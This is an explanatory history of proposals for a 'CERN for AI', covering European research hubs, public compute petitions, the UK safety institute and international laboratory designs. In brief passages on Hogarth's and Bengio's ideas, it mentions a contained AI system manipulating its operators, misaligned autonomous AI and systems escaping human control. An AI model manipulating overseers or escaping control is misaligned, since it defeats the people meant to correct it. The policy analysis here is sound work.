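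CLAIRE's founders were delighted with the White Paper. In DFKI's press release the next day, *CLAIRE, the world’s largest network for artificial intelligence research*, Slusallek identified the lighthouse with the CERN-inspired hub that CLAIRE had wanted since 2018. In Times Higher Education's *Scientists split as Europe paves way for ‘Cern of AI’* (2020), Hoos called the White Paper a step towards an AI equivalent of CERN and said he expected the hub to host up to 800 researchers. He said that CLAIRE really liked the phrase "critical mass", and that competing with Google sometimes required getting the right people together.

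This was a generous reading, because the Commission's description of the lighthouse did not mention CERN, visiting scientists or a large data centre, and the Commission gave it no budget, site or opening date. A centre that "coordinates" could equally be a campus for 800 people or an office in Brussels. In the next paragraph, the Commission wrote of "centres" and "networks" that should concentrate on promising sectors, such as health, transport and farming. The action that followed was to help create several centres for research excellence and testing, with European, national and private money and possibly a new legal instrument.

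ELLIS objected to concentrating the work in one place. Nuria Oliver, a computer scientist on its board, told Times Higher Education that ELLIS wanted a network of excellence more like EMBL, which has many sites. Daniela Diaconu, ELLIS's scientific coordinator, said that the label "AI" now covers so many needs that a single organisation could not address them all.

Diaconu's objection is strong against a plan to replace existing laboratories with one institute, but weaker against CLAIRE, which wanted a Europe-wide network as well as the hub. CLAIRE and ELLIS differed mainly over where the extra billion or so should go. Money spent on a hub could not also pay for laboratories in ten countries, and ELLIS could point to places such as Zurich, Cambridge and Tübingen that already had the people a new centre would have to attract.

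The hub's location was also a political problem. Governments with national AI strategies might fear that a central institution would undercut them. Hoos answered that leading researchers would visit the hub rather than move there, in return for sizeable grants. If each came for three months, 800 places would serve 3,200 researchers a year, about one in seven of the 21,000 people CLAIRE's laboratories then employed. These visits would greatly strengthen contacts between countries. They might be less help in competing with Google, whose research teams stay together for years, and they would not stop governments from competing to host the hub.

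CLAIRE continued to support the idea. In its response to the consultation that June, it saw considerable potential in a "CERN-inspired" lighthouse centre, according to AIhub's *CLAIRE endorses EU plan for AI and makes 10 key recommendations* (2020). The Commission had not mentioned CERN when it introduced the centre.

### What Europe funded instead

The Commission funded four networks. In March 2020, a month after the White Paper, it decided to fund one proposed by ELLIS, according to the group's list of milestones (ELLIS 2021). The €12 million grant would have run one full-size laboratory of the kind proposed in the 2018 letter for less than five months. The other three networks won money in the same competition. One continued the work of Humane AI, and another, TAILOR, brought together many researchers associated with CLAIRE to study how to combine learning with reasoning. The four networks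 received about €50 million in total, which would have funded the CLAIRE plan for less than three weeks.

A separate body, EuroHPC, handled shared computing. The EU and a large group of European countries had set it up in November 2018 to buy supercomputers for scientists and industry, with total funding of about €1 billion, according to Stix. CLAIRE's founders had named it as a body to work with. Its computing pool was large, but AI researchers had to share it with climate modellers and researchers in every other field that needed large calculations.

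Meanwhile, ELLIS began with smaller groups that existing institutions could pay for themselves. To qualify as an ELLIS "unit", a group had to spend at least €1.5 million a year for five years, including €300,000 a year on activities for the network. By December 2019 there were 17 units in ten European countries and Israel. Their hosts had jointly committed more than €200 million, according to ELLIS's position paper. The plan for an intergovernmental organisation made no progress. ELLIS admitted that the path to one was "more complex", and suggested that regions with an interest in technology might move faster than national governments.

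Baden-Württemberg had reserved money for an institute, and the first ELLIS Institute is in Tübingen, with a private endowment as well as public funding. ELLIS's *Ambitious multi-centric European AI lighthouse moving forward* announced the contract when the network had 34 units, whose hosts had committed more than €300 million. By then ELLIS had also adopted the Commission's word "lighthouse", and described its scattered units as a joint lighthouse with many centres. If the €300 million covered five years, an average unit had less than €2 million a year, compared with the €30 million that ELLIS had wanted for a full laboratory.

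CLAIRE became a non-profit association under Belgian law in January 2020. It lists administrative offices in eight cities, from Oslo to Rome, and letters of support from nine governments. Neither those governments nor the Commission built the hub.

The merits of ELLIS's case partly explain the outcome, but how each plan could begin probably mattered more. A network can grow one host at a time, with each host paying for something in its own city. A hub is useless until many governments agree on a site and a budget, and most of them will then be paying for a building in another country. CERN's founders could point to the cost of an accelerator to persuade governments to join, but in 2018 a single German state could still afford a good AI research laboratory.

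In June 2023, five years after its launch, CLAIRE (2023) was still calling for a large-scale public research centre.

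## 2021 to 2024: academics ask for public computing power

In May 2021, Kristian Kersting, a professor of AI at the Technical University of Darmstadt, called for a CERN for AI in *To the moon and back again*, a column for the German newspaper Die Welt. The idea was still for a research hub, which would search for the fundamental laws of intelligent behaviour and publish its results. Kersting admired CERN for bringing scientists together from around the world to work on basic questions. His "European Organization for AI Research" would combine deep learning with reasoning, much as De Raedt had wanted CLAIRE to do.

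Kersting wrote about computing power mainly as an energy problem. Training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had used an estimated 190,000 kilowatt-hours, enough to run a human brain, which needs about 20 watts, for more than a thousand years. He hoped basic research would make AI more efficient. He even thought it fortunate for the climate that very few groups had the equipment to train such a model. Less than two years later, he supported a petition for a public machine with 100,000 chips.

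### How universities fell behind

*Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost of building Google's first transformer in 2017 at less than $1,000. The computing for Google's Gemini Ultra cost almost $200 million in 2023, as much as some universities spend in a year.

Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, measured the effect on universities in a set of 650 notable models. Of the quarter that used the most computing power for their time, university laboratories built about 65 per cent in the early 2010s but only about 10 per cent in the early 2020s. Of the 23 models with more than a billion weights that appeared in 2022, companies built 16 on their own and universities built one.

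In 2024 Princeton University announced it would buy 300 H100s, which were then the best chips for training AI. In the same week Meta announced it would buy 350,000. Princeton's purchase still made it one of the best-equipped universities in the world. Academics who had any such chips typically had between one and eight, according to Klyman and colleagues.

For a while, academics who could not build models like the best ones could still study those that companies released. In 2021, about 3 per cent of the papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, examined or experimented with Google's BERT model. But when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it did not disclose the model's size, design or training data, so academics could not properly examine it. Public computing power, which had been one item among several in CLAIRE's 2018 plan for a hub, therefore became the main demand.

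### LAION's petition for 100,000 chips

Two weeks after GPT-4 appeared, the German non-profit LAION started a petition for an international, publicly funded supercomputing centre. LAION was best known for its collections of pictures and captions, which had been used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. *Petition for keeping up the progress tempo on AI research* (Schuhmann, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) was addressed to the European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. It called for a centre "analogous to the CERN project in scale and impact", with at least 100,000 of the best chips available.

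Germany's largest scientific supercomputer, JUWELS in Jülich, had about 4,000 chips. According to Hahn, in *Open-source AI*, Jenia Jitsev, a founder of LAION who led a research group in Jülich, said that even machines of that size were too small compared with those in the big companies' laboratories. If 10,000 leading chips need about eleven weeks to train a model like GPT-4, the 100,000 that LAION requested would need about eight days. LAION was therefore asking for a machine that could match those of the leading companies at the time.

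Christoph Schuhmann, another founder and a computer science teacher in Hamburg, estimated the cost at $1 billion to $5 billion, or $10,000 to $50,000 per chip, in an interview with Smith (2023), *‘Combat godlike AI with benevolent godlike AI’*. A leading chip then sold for about $30,000, so the lower figure would not have paid for the chips, let alone the building and electricity. The upper figure is about four years of member states' contributions to CERN.

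Specialists in machine learning and supercomputing would run the centre, and elected institutions in the participating countries would oversee it. Researchers anywhere could use and improve its models. Small companies and public authorities could adapt the models to their own needs while keeping control of the weights and their data. Schuhmann wanted a board of AI professors, open-source researchers and people from medium-sized businesses to decide quickly who could use the chips, after basic security checks.

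LAION's founders were also responding to an open letter published a week earlier, which had called for a pause in training the most powerful models. They thought a pause would fail because companies and governments would carry on in secret, while the public researchers who might have examined their work would stop. They wanted public researchers to have strong models of their own, with open weights and training data. Outsiders could then see what a model had learned from, look for faults and test remedies. They can do much less when a company only lets them send questions to a model and read the answers.

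This is a good argument about faults that harm a model's own users, such as bias or bad medical advice, because the developers can correct the next version and users will want to switch to it. It is weaker against deliberate misuse, since a criminal can keep the old weights and remove their safeguards. Schuhmann answered that computer viruses had not overwhelmed the internet, as people in the 1990s had feared they would, because most users wanted to keep it safe. But that depends on defenders keeping up with attackers, which may not be possible for every danger.

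The petition partly allowed for this by asking for safety laboratories with different security levels, like those in biology, where leading experts would do high-risk work and develop countermeasures. But high-security biological laboratories do not give the public samples of the viruses they study, whereas the proposed centre was committed to releasing open models. Schuhmann and colleagues left regulation to democratic institutions and did not say when a model would be too dangerous to release.

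The petition closed on 28 June 2023 with 3,627 signatures. Its supporters included Kersting, Jürgen Schmidhuber, a well-known AI researcher in Switzerland, and Thomas Wolf, a founder of the open-source AI company Hugging Face. It is unclear whether any government formally received it, because openPetition's *Securing Our Digital Future* (2023) gives 1 June as the submission date but also says the petitioner did not submit it. None of the five addressees built the centre, though the European Commission later chose the same number of chips, about 100,000, for each of its planned AI gigafactories.

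### What CLAIRE wanted besides machines

Two days before the petition closed in 2023, CLAIRE again called for a public research centre in its statement *AI made in Europe*. One of the statement's five opening points is the lack of "massive, unified and AI-specific" computing. It describes a CERN for AI that combines publicly owned and operated infrastructure with advanced research and with development that companies can share before they compete. This description puts the infrastructure first, whereas in 2018 CLAIRE had described a meeting place for scientists that would have a large data centre.

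CLAIRE still asked for much more than chips, including long-term funding for Europe's existing research networks, grants for individual researchers and stronger leadership on AI at the top of the Commission. It also wanted immediate investment in generative AI and language processing, which it said European programmes covered poorly.

Hoos and Irgens, who prepared the statement, compared the situation with the 1990s, when the company Celera Genomics set out to sequence the human genome for profit. They said governments responded with a massive public effort to keep the knowledge available to everyone. But the public project began in 1990, eight years before Celera existed. The comparison is less encouraging as a result, because the public side had a long head start in genetics and would start well behind in AI. A public model would also need a successor within a year or two, whereas the genome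 sequence stays useful.

That October, in an article responding to the Commission president's annual speech, Hoos and Irgens blamed Europe's position on a lack of scale and focus. They wrote that American companies had succeeded by concentrating large teams of experts, vast computing resources and huge amounts of data on clear objectives. They said the Commission had spread its money over many modest projects, in effect returning it to the member states.

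Hoos and Irgens again used CERN as their model, but mostly for what visiting scientists take home from it. They wanted a publicly funded centre for large-scale AI research that would benefit industry and society as well as academics. They did not name an objective for it, so it could have been large and still lacked focus.

### A Swiss-led network that shares supercomputers

In January 2024, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, the Swiss foreign ministry and the technical universities ETH Zurich and EPFL launched the International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN). Two of their four partners were the centres responsible for Alps in Switzerland and LUMI in Finland, which were among the most powerful public supercomputers in Europe. The other two were ELLIS and Data Science Africa, which trains and connects data scientists across the continent.

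ICAIN lends existing machines to people who have none. ETH Zurich (2024) explained at the launch that researchers apply with a project and use only the resources they cannot get elsewhere. They must publish their results and be open about their models and training data. Swissinfo's *How a Swiss-led global network fosters greater access to AI* describes three pilot projects from the first year. Two supported African research, including work on weather prediction and crop diseases. The third was for the International Committee of the Red Cross, which hoped to use language models to make sense of its case files and field notes while keeping control of confidential data.

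Neither ETH Zurich's announcement nor the foreign ministry's account, *Swiss Confederation at the heart of an initiative for global access* (FDFA, 2024), mentioned CERN. The comparison seems to have come later. In July 2025 Mary-Anne Hartley, who leads ICAIN's medical and humanitarian projects, told an audience in Geneva that they could think of ICAIN as a "CERN for AI", according to Digital Watch's *Democratizing AI* (2025). She admired how CERN had persuaded potential competitors to work together. She also said that compute and data were useless without talent, including people who know where a model would help.

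ICAIN started quickly because its partners already owned the computers. A model that recognises diseased cassava leaves needs only a tiny fraction of the computing power that GPT-4 did, so sharing these computers can help researchers in Kenya or Uganda a lot, though it does little to reduce the gap with Meta. The network also depends on generosity, since partners donate computing time and, as Hartley said, many people work for it out of goodwill. The founders planned to have ICAIN's organisation in place by 2025, but that July ITU still described Katharina Frey of the foreign ministry as the network's "future" executive director.

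### An institute for scientists who use AI

In April 2024, the European Commission's seven-member Group of Chief Scientific Advisors delivered *Successful and timely uptake of Artificial Intelligence in science in the EU*, which recommends a European Distributed Institute for AI in Science (EDIRAS). The advisers also call it a distributed "CERN for AI in research". EDIRAS would provide "massive" computing power, cloud services, carefully checked datasets, access to specialists from different fields, and training. A separate council would give researchers grants.

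Kersting and CLAIRE wanted scientists to improve AI itself, whereas EDIRAS would mainly help scientists use it, in any subject from physics to history and especially in fields where few people did. The advisers wrote that EDIRAS should not have a single flagship objective, although tightly defined projects were one of the things Marcus had envied most about CERN. They also found that many scholars, including top AI experts, barely knew how to get access to the tools and machines Europe already had, so at least some of the shortage was of information and help.

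Hoos told Science|Business (*EU science advisers back call for a 'CERN for AI'*, 2024) that he was thrilled the idea was gaining support, but he thought this version was too narrow because AI for manufacturing, engineering and public administration mattered too. He also wanted a central site with supercomputers used only for AI, and feared that the Commission could create a distributed institute cheaply by renaming programmes that were not working well. Nicole Grobert, who chaired the advisers, replied that EDIRAS would include existing facilities but would also need heavy investment in new ones. She said a single physical institute was out of date when so many people worked from home.

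In *How Europe can show leadership for AI in science*, Grobert, Kruusmaa and Melloni (2024) added that a distributed institute would be open to researchers from every university and discipline, while a central one could draw the best people away from their universities and companies. They also cited a review panel that had called the centralised governance of Britain's Alan Turing Institute "a hindrance" because it did not represent the whole research community.

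The Turing example supports a distributed institute less than it seems to, because the panel complained about who governed the Turing. CERN has one main site but gives every member state a vote. CLAIRE's plan for a hub staffed by visitors had also answered the worry about losing staff. A better argument for a distributed institute was that member states would struggle to agree on a single location, as a Commission source told Science|Business. Choosing a location had also been an obstacle in 2020.

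The advisers gave no budget. CLAIRE and the robotics association euRobotics were asking for €100 billion over six years, or nearly €17 billion a year. CLAIRE's 2018 plan would have cost about €1 billion a year, though the later request may well have covered more than a CERN for AI. The Commission source expected EDIRAS to begin as a pilot within the EU's existing research programme and expand from 2028. The Commission later took a similar route with its science programme RAISE.

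### Machines without a research programme

Critics of these plans can object that even a very large supercomputer is not a CERN unless it comes with a research programme and permanent staff. Hoos and Irgens, in *The European Commission is playing with words*, made a similar complaint about the Commission's later plans for supercomputers and research grants. They attributed CERN's success to its independence, its treaty, its secure long-term funding, and having talent and equipment in one place.

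Supporters of shared computing can reply that CERN's users also bring their own research questions. Kimmo Koski, who ran the Finnish centre behind LUMI, told Science|Business that expanding Europe's existing supercomputers would be cheaper and better than starting from scratch. CLAIRE's own hub would have had no permanent scientists, which weakens any case it makes for requiring them.

This reply is fair up to a point, but chips can't be shared the way collider data can. Thousands of physicists can study the same collisions at once, while a chip working for one group is unavailable to everyone else. If LAION's board had divided 100,000 chips equally among 1,000 research groups, Marta's group in Lisbon would have received 100. She could have run many useful experiments with them, but training a model like GPT-4 would have taken her nearly 22 years.

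To train such a model in eight days, the board would have had to give the whole machine to one project and make the other groups wait. Everyone could then have studied the finished model, as physicists share their data. So a public machine on this scale needs a research programme after all, at least for its largest runs, because somebody has to decide which few models to train for everyone to use.

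A public computing centre also needs permanent engineers. Chips fail during long training runs, and splitting a model across thousands of them is a specialised job. Besiroglu and colleagues note that universities seldom have such staff, because doctoral students in machine learning usually work alone or in small teams. LAION's founders asked for experts to operate their centre, and the Commission's advisers included specialists and training in EDIRAS. These people are expensive. An average computer science professor in the United States earned $113,000 a year, while research scientists at companies such as Meta earned about $335,000, according to Klyman and colleagues. Neither LAION nor the advisers said how many engineers they would hire or what they would pay them.

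## 2023: the phrase becomes attached to AI safety

On 13 April 2023, the Financial Times published a proposal by the investor Ian Hogarth to confine the most powerful AI models. Like LAION, which had asked governments two weeks earlier for 100,000 chips so that outsiders could examine powerful models, Hogarth compared his plan to CERN. He wanted a public institution because he feared that companies' AI research would succeed, whereas earlier advocates had wanted one because that research was too narrow or because universities could not afford to keep up with it.

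Many people in the field became alarmed that spring. ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users within two months of its release (Mannie, 2023), and GPT-4 followed in March. Hogarth (2023) wrote in *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* that GPT-4 scored in the top 10 per cent on the bar exam, while the previous version had scored in the bottom 10 per cent. He and Marcus signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause. In early May, *The 'godfather of AI' says he's scared tech will get smarter* (Hamilton, 2023) reported the second thoughts of Geoffrey Hinton, whose research had helped create deep learning. In late May, dozens of experts warned that AI could endanger humanity much as pandemics or nuclear weapons could.

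Yoshua Bengio had told the Geneva summit in 2017 that human-level AI was a long way off. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), he wrote that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had shortened his forecast for superhuman AI from 20 to 100 years to 5 to 20 years. Language models had become much more competent just by getting larger, so he thought minor changes to the algorithms might close the remaining gaps within a few years. If he was right, an institution that published everything it learned about intelligence might help someone build a machine that nobody could control.

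### Hogarth's island

Hogarth was an insider who had backed more than 50 AI start-ups and owned a small share of Anthropic. By "God-like AI" he meant a superintelligent computer that learns and develops by itself and can transform the world around it. He believed that a few companies were racing to build one, each convinced that the result would be safest under its own control. They were doing little research on alignment, which tries to make an AI system pursue the goals people intend. In 2021, according to his own survey, the leading laboratories together employed fewer than 100 alignment researchers. Alignment researchers made up about 2 per cent of the staff at DeepMind and 7 per cent at OpenAI.

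Hogarth looked to biology for a solution. Governments allow companies to sell new drugs after clinical trials, but they impose much stricter rules on experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and have sometimes halted such experiments. He wanted narrow AI systems to be regulated like drugs, and God-like AI like the virus experiments. In a thought experiment he called "The Island", experts trying to build God-like AI would work in one highly secure facility with no connection to outside networks. Any attempt to build it elsewhere would be illegal. Companies could sell a system "off-island" only once it was provably safe.

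Hogarth argued that CERN offered a precedent for "removing the profit motive from potentially dangerous research" and giving the work to an intergovernmental organisation. He also said he would support a practical plan to turn the AI companies into a "Cern-like organisation".

CERN is a weak precedent for the Island. Nobody was making money from particle collisions, so CERN's founders had no profit motive to remove, and they did not try to outlaw accelerators elsewhere. The Island would also have to keep secret much of what CERN's treaty would require it to publish. A closer precedent is the American plan of 1946 to put the world's dangerous nuclear work under a single international authority, which the Soviet Union rejected. Hogarth mainly took from CERN the idea of public ownership by several governments. His proposal matches what Jonas wanted, a guarded site to end the race between companies,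 but Marta would have needed a security clearance to work there.

Hogarth thought governments could enforce his plan by regulating access to the new chips that companies were waiting for that year. That is plausible, because a training run that needs tens of thousands of specialised chips is hard to hide. His requirement of proof before a system could leave the island is harder to apply. He wrote that developers could not yet show in advance how a large language model would behave. Until they could, the requirement would amount to a ban on selling the most advanced systems.

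Bengio also warned that a sealed-off system might influence the operators who have to communicate with it, and that somebody could leak or steal its weights. He thought isolation might be one useful precaution among several.

### Marcus wants an agency, and perhaps a laboratory

In April Marcus also returned to the subject of international institutions. In The Economist, he and Anka Reuel proposed a "global, neutral, non-profit International Agency for AI", in which governments, companies, academics and others would look for rules and technical solutions. He repeated the idea at a US Senate hearing on 16 May, where OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, surprised him by supporting it.

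The agency differed somewhat from a CERN for AI. In the TIME article *In the Rush to AI, We Can’t Afford to Trust Big Tech*, Marcus wrote that the first step was to let independent scientists examine AI systems before their wide release, as in a clinical trial. He wrote that the world might "ultimately" need something like CERN, international and neutral but devoted to AI safety.

Others were less careful to separate a laboratory from a regulator. A speaker quoted in *Some quotes from Tuesday’s Senate hearing on AI* referred to "a model being CERN and nuclear energy" and then immediately turned to nuclear proliferation. The second half of that model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes safety standards and checks that countries do not divert nuclear energy to military use. CERN is a physics laboratory and does not carry out inspections. Yet in a statement to a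 later Senate forum, Omaar grouped a CERN for AI with an IAEA for AI as bodies to coordinate policy or regulation.

The confusion is understandable, because people who feared a catastrophe wanted both a shared laboratory and inspectors. Inspectors can enforce rules only if somebody knows how to tell a safe model from a dangerous one, and in 2023 hardly anybody did. But a government can join a laboratory without accepting inspections, which is much easier than agreeing to let an inspector stop its own companies from releasing a product.

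### What Sunak said, and what newspapers reported

In early June, as Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, prepared to visit President Biden in Washington, The Times reported that Downing Street was considering a global AI authority in London, modelled on the IAEA. The Times cited a minister and an unnamed government official, according to the agency summary in Eastern Mirror's *UK PM Rishi Sunak planning global AI watchdog* (2023). The summary does not mention CERN. A few days later, according to Fox News, the Financial Times reported that Sunak's proposals to Biden would include a "CERN for AI".

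The Wilson Center's *Sunak Meets with Biden* describes a plan for a summit, a watchdog like the IAEA and an international research body "under the auspices of CERN". Taken literally, this would have made AI research a project of the physics laboratory, which is not what anyone else understood by "CERN for AI". The same article wrongly calls the United States an associate member of CERN, so the wording is probably imprecise.

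Sunak's public statements that week were more modest. On 7 June, in the UK Government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he said that no country could make AI safe alone and that it would take a global effort. The announcement was for a summit in Britain that autumn. It also listed £100 million for an expert taskforce and £900 million for computing power, including a supercomputer, both national projects.

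The next day the two leaders spoke to reporters at the White House. Biden (2023), in *The President's News Conference With Prime Minister Rishi Sunak*, said he was looking to Britain to lead an effort by a group of nations that autumn. Sunak said they had agreed to work together on AI safety, "including multilaterally", and mentioned joint research on AI alongside quantum technology and semiconductors. Neither mentioned CERN. In the AI passages of the UK Government's *The Atlantic Declaration*, the agreement they released that day, the two governments promised closer cooperation and the United States promised to attend the summit. They named several existing international bodies but did not propose a new one.

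Sunak (2023), in *PM London Tech Week speech*, said on 12 June that he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation, which is close to the idea The Times had reported. He again used the comparison he had made in Washington, to the annual United Nations climate conferences, where governments negotiate rather than run a laboratory together.

So there is good evidence that the idea circulated around Downing Street, and Sunak may have raised it with Biden in private, but none of these statements shows him calling for it publicly. Supporters nevertheless soon wrote as if he had. On 8 June, Marcus (2023) wrote in *Two Models of AI Oversight* that Sunak had "explicitly called for a CERN for AI", but did not quote him. Later that month, CLAIRE said that Sunak had publicly embraced a key element of its own vision, a large publicly funded research centre, and had discussed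 it with Biden.

CLAIRE's claim is also doubtful because its centre was meant to make European AI research and industry competitive, while Sunak was talking about guarding against the dangers of AI. Even if he had used the phrase, he could have meant an institution that CLAIRE would not have wanted.

On 21 June the Financial Times, which had published the original report, printed a letter headlined "Talk of a Cern for AI is just rhetoric — don't be fooled". CLAIRE includes the letter in its reading list on the idea. The headline fairly described the British episode, because neither Sunak's statements nor the agreement with Biden included a budget, a site or a list of members for such a laboratory.

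### Blair and Hague's national laboratory

The most detailed British proposal came from outside the government. On 13 June the Tony Blair Institute published *A New National Purpose* (Macon-Cooney, Phillips and colleagues, 2023), a joint report by Blair, a former Labour prime minister, and William Hague, a former Conservative leader. The report called for a national laboratory provisionally named Sentinel.

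Blair and Hague proposed a national laboratory, Sentinel, that would work with companies to "test, understand and control safe AI", according to Times Higher Education's *Blair and Hague urge creation of new national AI laboratory*. It would replace the Alan Turing Institute, which they said had failed to keep Britain at the forefront of AI. The Independent's *UK should set up ‘national lab’ to become world leader in AI* reports that Sentinel would also work with other countries.

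According to extracts in *Tony Blair Institute AI Safety Work*, Sentinel would "loosely resemble" a CERN for AI and aim to become the "brain" of an international regulator. It would need strong information security to keep dangerous models from hostile actors and to contain dangerous systems. Macon-Cooney and colleagues expected an ordinary public laboratory to fail, but pointed to Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal, as evidence that public money could support first-rate AI research.

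Sentinel would be a safety laboratory, and a sensible answer to the shortage of expertise that any regulator would face. But European governments founded CERN together because none of them could match American physics alone, whereas Britain would found Sentinel by itself and then invite others to take part. Macon-Cooney and colleagues were open about the national motive, warning that without such a laboratory Britain might become irrelevant to the development of AI.

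Starting alone is much faster than negotiating a treaty. The difficulty would come when the laboratory tried to make judgements for the regulator. Suppose Sentinel judged a French company's model too dangerous to release, a decision that might well benefit a British competitor. France would have paid nothing towards the laboratory and had no vote in running it, whereas CERN's member states take part in its decisions.

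### Bengio combines CERN with the IAEA

On 24 June Bengio published his answers to 22 objections from people who doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe. He included a small calculation, which asks readers to estimate four probabilities. P_A is the chance that within ten years people will know how to build a superhuman AI system at a cost a midsize company can afford. P_B is the chance that somebody will then deliberately tell one to do something catastrophic, and P_C the chance that somebody will give it instructions that make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned. P_D is the chance that existing defences will protect us anyway. The risk of catastrophe is roughly

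P_A × [1 − (1 − P_B) × (1 − P_C)] × (1 − P_D).

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of the two mistakes happens. A reader who puts every probability at 50 per cent gets 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.5, or about 19 per cent.

Bengio noted that cutting the number of organisations with access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the overall risk by almost as much. If 1,000 organisations have such a system, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of misusing it, the chance that at least one will do so is about 9.5 per cent. If only one organisation has it, the chance is 0.01 per cent. This is the simplest argument for a single international laboratory, but it assumes that the laboratory is no more likely to make a mistake than anyone else, and that nobody builds a rival system in secret.

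Bengio tried to address both assumptions. Carefully trained people in the laboratory would follow rigorous procedures, like those for handling nuclear material, and a committee would make important decisions, such as what to ask a new system in its first tests. Governments would watch for secret projects elsewhere and punish states that started them. He thought rogue groups would probably have less money and fewer top scientists, though he did not expect treaties to stop all of them.

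He therefore wanted the laboratory to build defences as well. Ideally, neutral international organisations, which he described as "a combination of IAEA and CERN for AI", would control the most powerful AI. They would develop safe systems that could also help to fight rogue ones, but would not release the code, the weights or even some of the engineering tricks behind them. He wanted researchers to keep sharing work that did not endanger the public.

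The defensive role makes this a frontier laboratory and a much more expensive institution than Sentinel. A laboratory that only tests other people's models can manage without the best one, but one whose AI has to defeat a rogue system needs models at least as strong as that system. It would have to keep up with the companies' spending every year, or governments would have to stop the companies from competing. Bengio's other answers suggest he favoured the second course, since he thought the safest path was to move the development of the most powerful systems from companies and single countries to international organisations.

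Combining CERN with the IAEA also creates a conflict of interest. The IAEA's inspections of nuclear plants are credible partly because it does not compete with them to sell electricity. An AI organisation that both inspected models and built the strongest one would be judging its rivals, and somebody else would have to inspect it. Bengio wrote of "organizations" in the plural, so he may have intended to separate the two jobs. Academic papers that year, and a proposal called MAGIC, described in more detail how such a body might work.

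### Britain gets a summit and an institute

Marcus revived his phrase on 26 October, a week before Sunak's summit, this time as a "CERN for AI safety". He recalled that his 2017 proposal had been about AI for medicine, although the mission in his Times essay was to teach machines to read. He made the same argument as before about the limits of university and company laboratories.

Safety had become the main example. Marcus wrote that nobody could guarantee that a language model would stick to the facts, resist users' attempts to trick it into unethical answers, or foresee the harm its advice might do. He thought Anthropic's "Constitutional AI", which trains a model to follow written principles, was the best idea so far but still inadequate.

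Unlike Hogarth, Marcus did not want to confine AI research to one place. He also worried that the summit would focus on machines that might escape human control in future, and neglect what criminals and terrorists could do with existing ones. The kind of safety laboratory he wanted would work partly on fake videos in election campaigns. It could share much of that work openly, so it would be more like CERN than Hogarth's island would.

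The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. On the second day Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. Its mission was to prevent "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, according to the UK Government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Its first task was to test powerful new models before their release. The institute grew out of Sunak's £100 million taskforce, which Hogarth had chaired since June, and he went on to chair the institute.

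The American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced at the summit that the United States would set up its own institute, separate from Britain's, although the two governments had just agreed to cooperate on AI safety. She said that countries had to work together on global problems but that "we will compete as nations", BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported.

The summit brought governments together, as CERN's Council does, but it had no laboratory. The institute had scientists but answered only to the British government, which could cut its budget or close it without asking any other country. No treaty obliged the institute to publish its results. The £100 million for the taskforce was less than a tenth of what CERN's member states pay in a year.

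The institute also had nothing like CERN's accelerators. It examined models that belonged to companies, and it depended on their consent. Sunak announced in June that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised the taskforce "early or priority access", but he did not mention any penalty for a company that changed its mind. The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic understandably welcomed the summit in the government's press release, since the British plan let their companies keep their most valuable work, which Hogarth's island would have taken away.

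Britain gained speed, opening the institute less than five months after Sunak's visit to Washington, whereas CERN's founders needed nearly five years. The institute could also hire specialists and negotiate with companies without waiting for a dozen governments to agree. PoliticsHome has since described it as well placed to become the world's leading "kitemarking" service, a term taken from the British quality mark for safe products.

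## 2023 and 2024: the laboratory proposals in detail

Britain's new institute could examine a company's models only with its consent. *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, published in July 2023 by Lewis Ho of Google DeepMind and ten co-authors, had already discussed how an international laboratory might handle the same problem. Bengio was one of the co-authors, and others worked at OpenAI and universities.

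"International Institutions for Advanced AI", a 2023 paper, described four possible institutions. One would assess the scientific evidence about AI, and another would set safety standards. An AI Safety Project would do technical research, and a Frontier AI Collaborative would give more countries access to advanced AI. Of the four, only the Safety Project was modelled on CERN. Its other model was ITER, the experimental fusion reactor under construction in France.

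### A laboratory that borrows its models

The AI Safety Project would have its own chips and engineers, but it would study models that companies had built. Ho and colleagues argued that because everyone benefits from research that makes AI safer, whoever pays for it, each company and country is tempted to leave the expense to others. A joint laboratory would split the cost among them. It might also attract researchers who would otherwise work on something else.

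CERN's members are states, but Ho and colleagues thought the Project could include companies and charities, which had much of the expertise. They expected the American and British governments to start it with the leading AI companies, and wanted many more countries to join later. The Project would publish whatever helped make AI safe. Its members could own other inventions jointly or license them cheaply, much as CERN does.

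One concern for Ho and colleagues was that the Project would take safety researchers away from the companies. A researcher who works beside the team training a model hears about problems early and can argue against risky decisions. Ho and colleagues suggested that researchers could hold posts at both places. This would help, but a researcher's contract with the company might forbid telling the Project about a fault discovered there.

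Ho and colleagues also doubted that companies would give the Project enough access to their models. A visitor with access to a model's weights might copy them, and even one who can only send questions can use the answers to train an imitation. They therefore wanted to give researchers the level of access their work required. Researchers can test a model for dangerous abilities by sending it questions. Those who study the calculations inside a network need the weights, but they may not need those of the newest model.

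That is a sensible division, though researchers cannot use an old model to study a behaviour that first appears in a new one. An essay from Chatham House, a London think tank, adds that good researchers may not want to work at an institution that learns about the best models late. It also warns that companies with much more money and knowledge could come to dominate the laboratory. Ho and colleagues left open whether the Project would be the best way to make AI safer.

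### A shared source of advanced AI

The Frontier AI Collaborative could develop its own systems, buy access from companies, or pay them to build what its members needed, so it might never train a frontier model itself. Ho and colleagues compared it to Gavi, an alliance that negotiates bulk purchases of vaccines for poor countries. They feared that commercial AI would handle some languages badly, cost too much, or come with restrictions that prevented people from adapting it.

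They also suggested, more tentatively, that the Collaborative could make the world more stable. Governments could offer access to its systems as a reward for accepting safety rules. If a neutral group of countries had strong AI, falling behind a rival would matter less. The group could also use its AI to find and repair weaknesses in computer networks before attackers exploited them.

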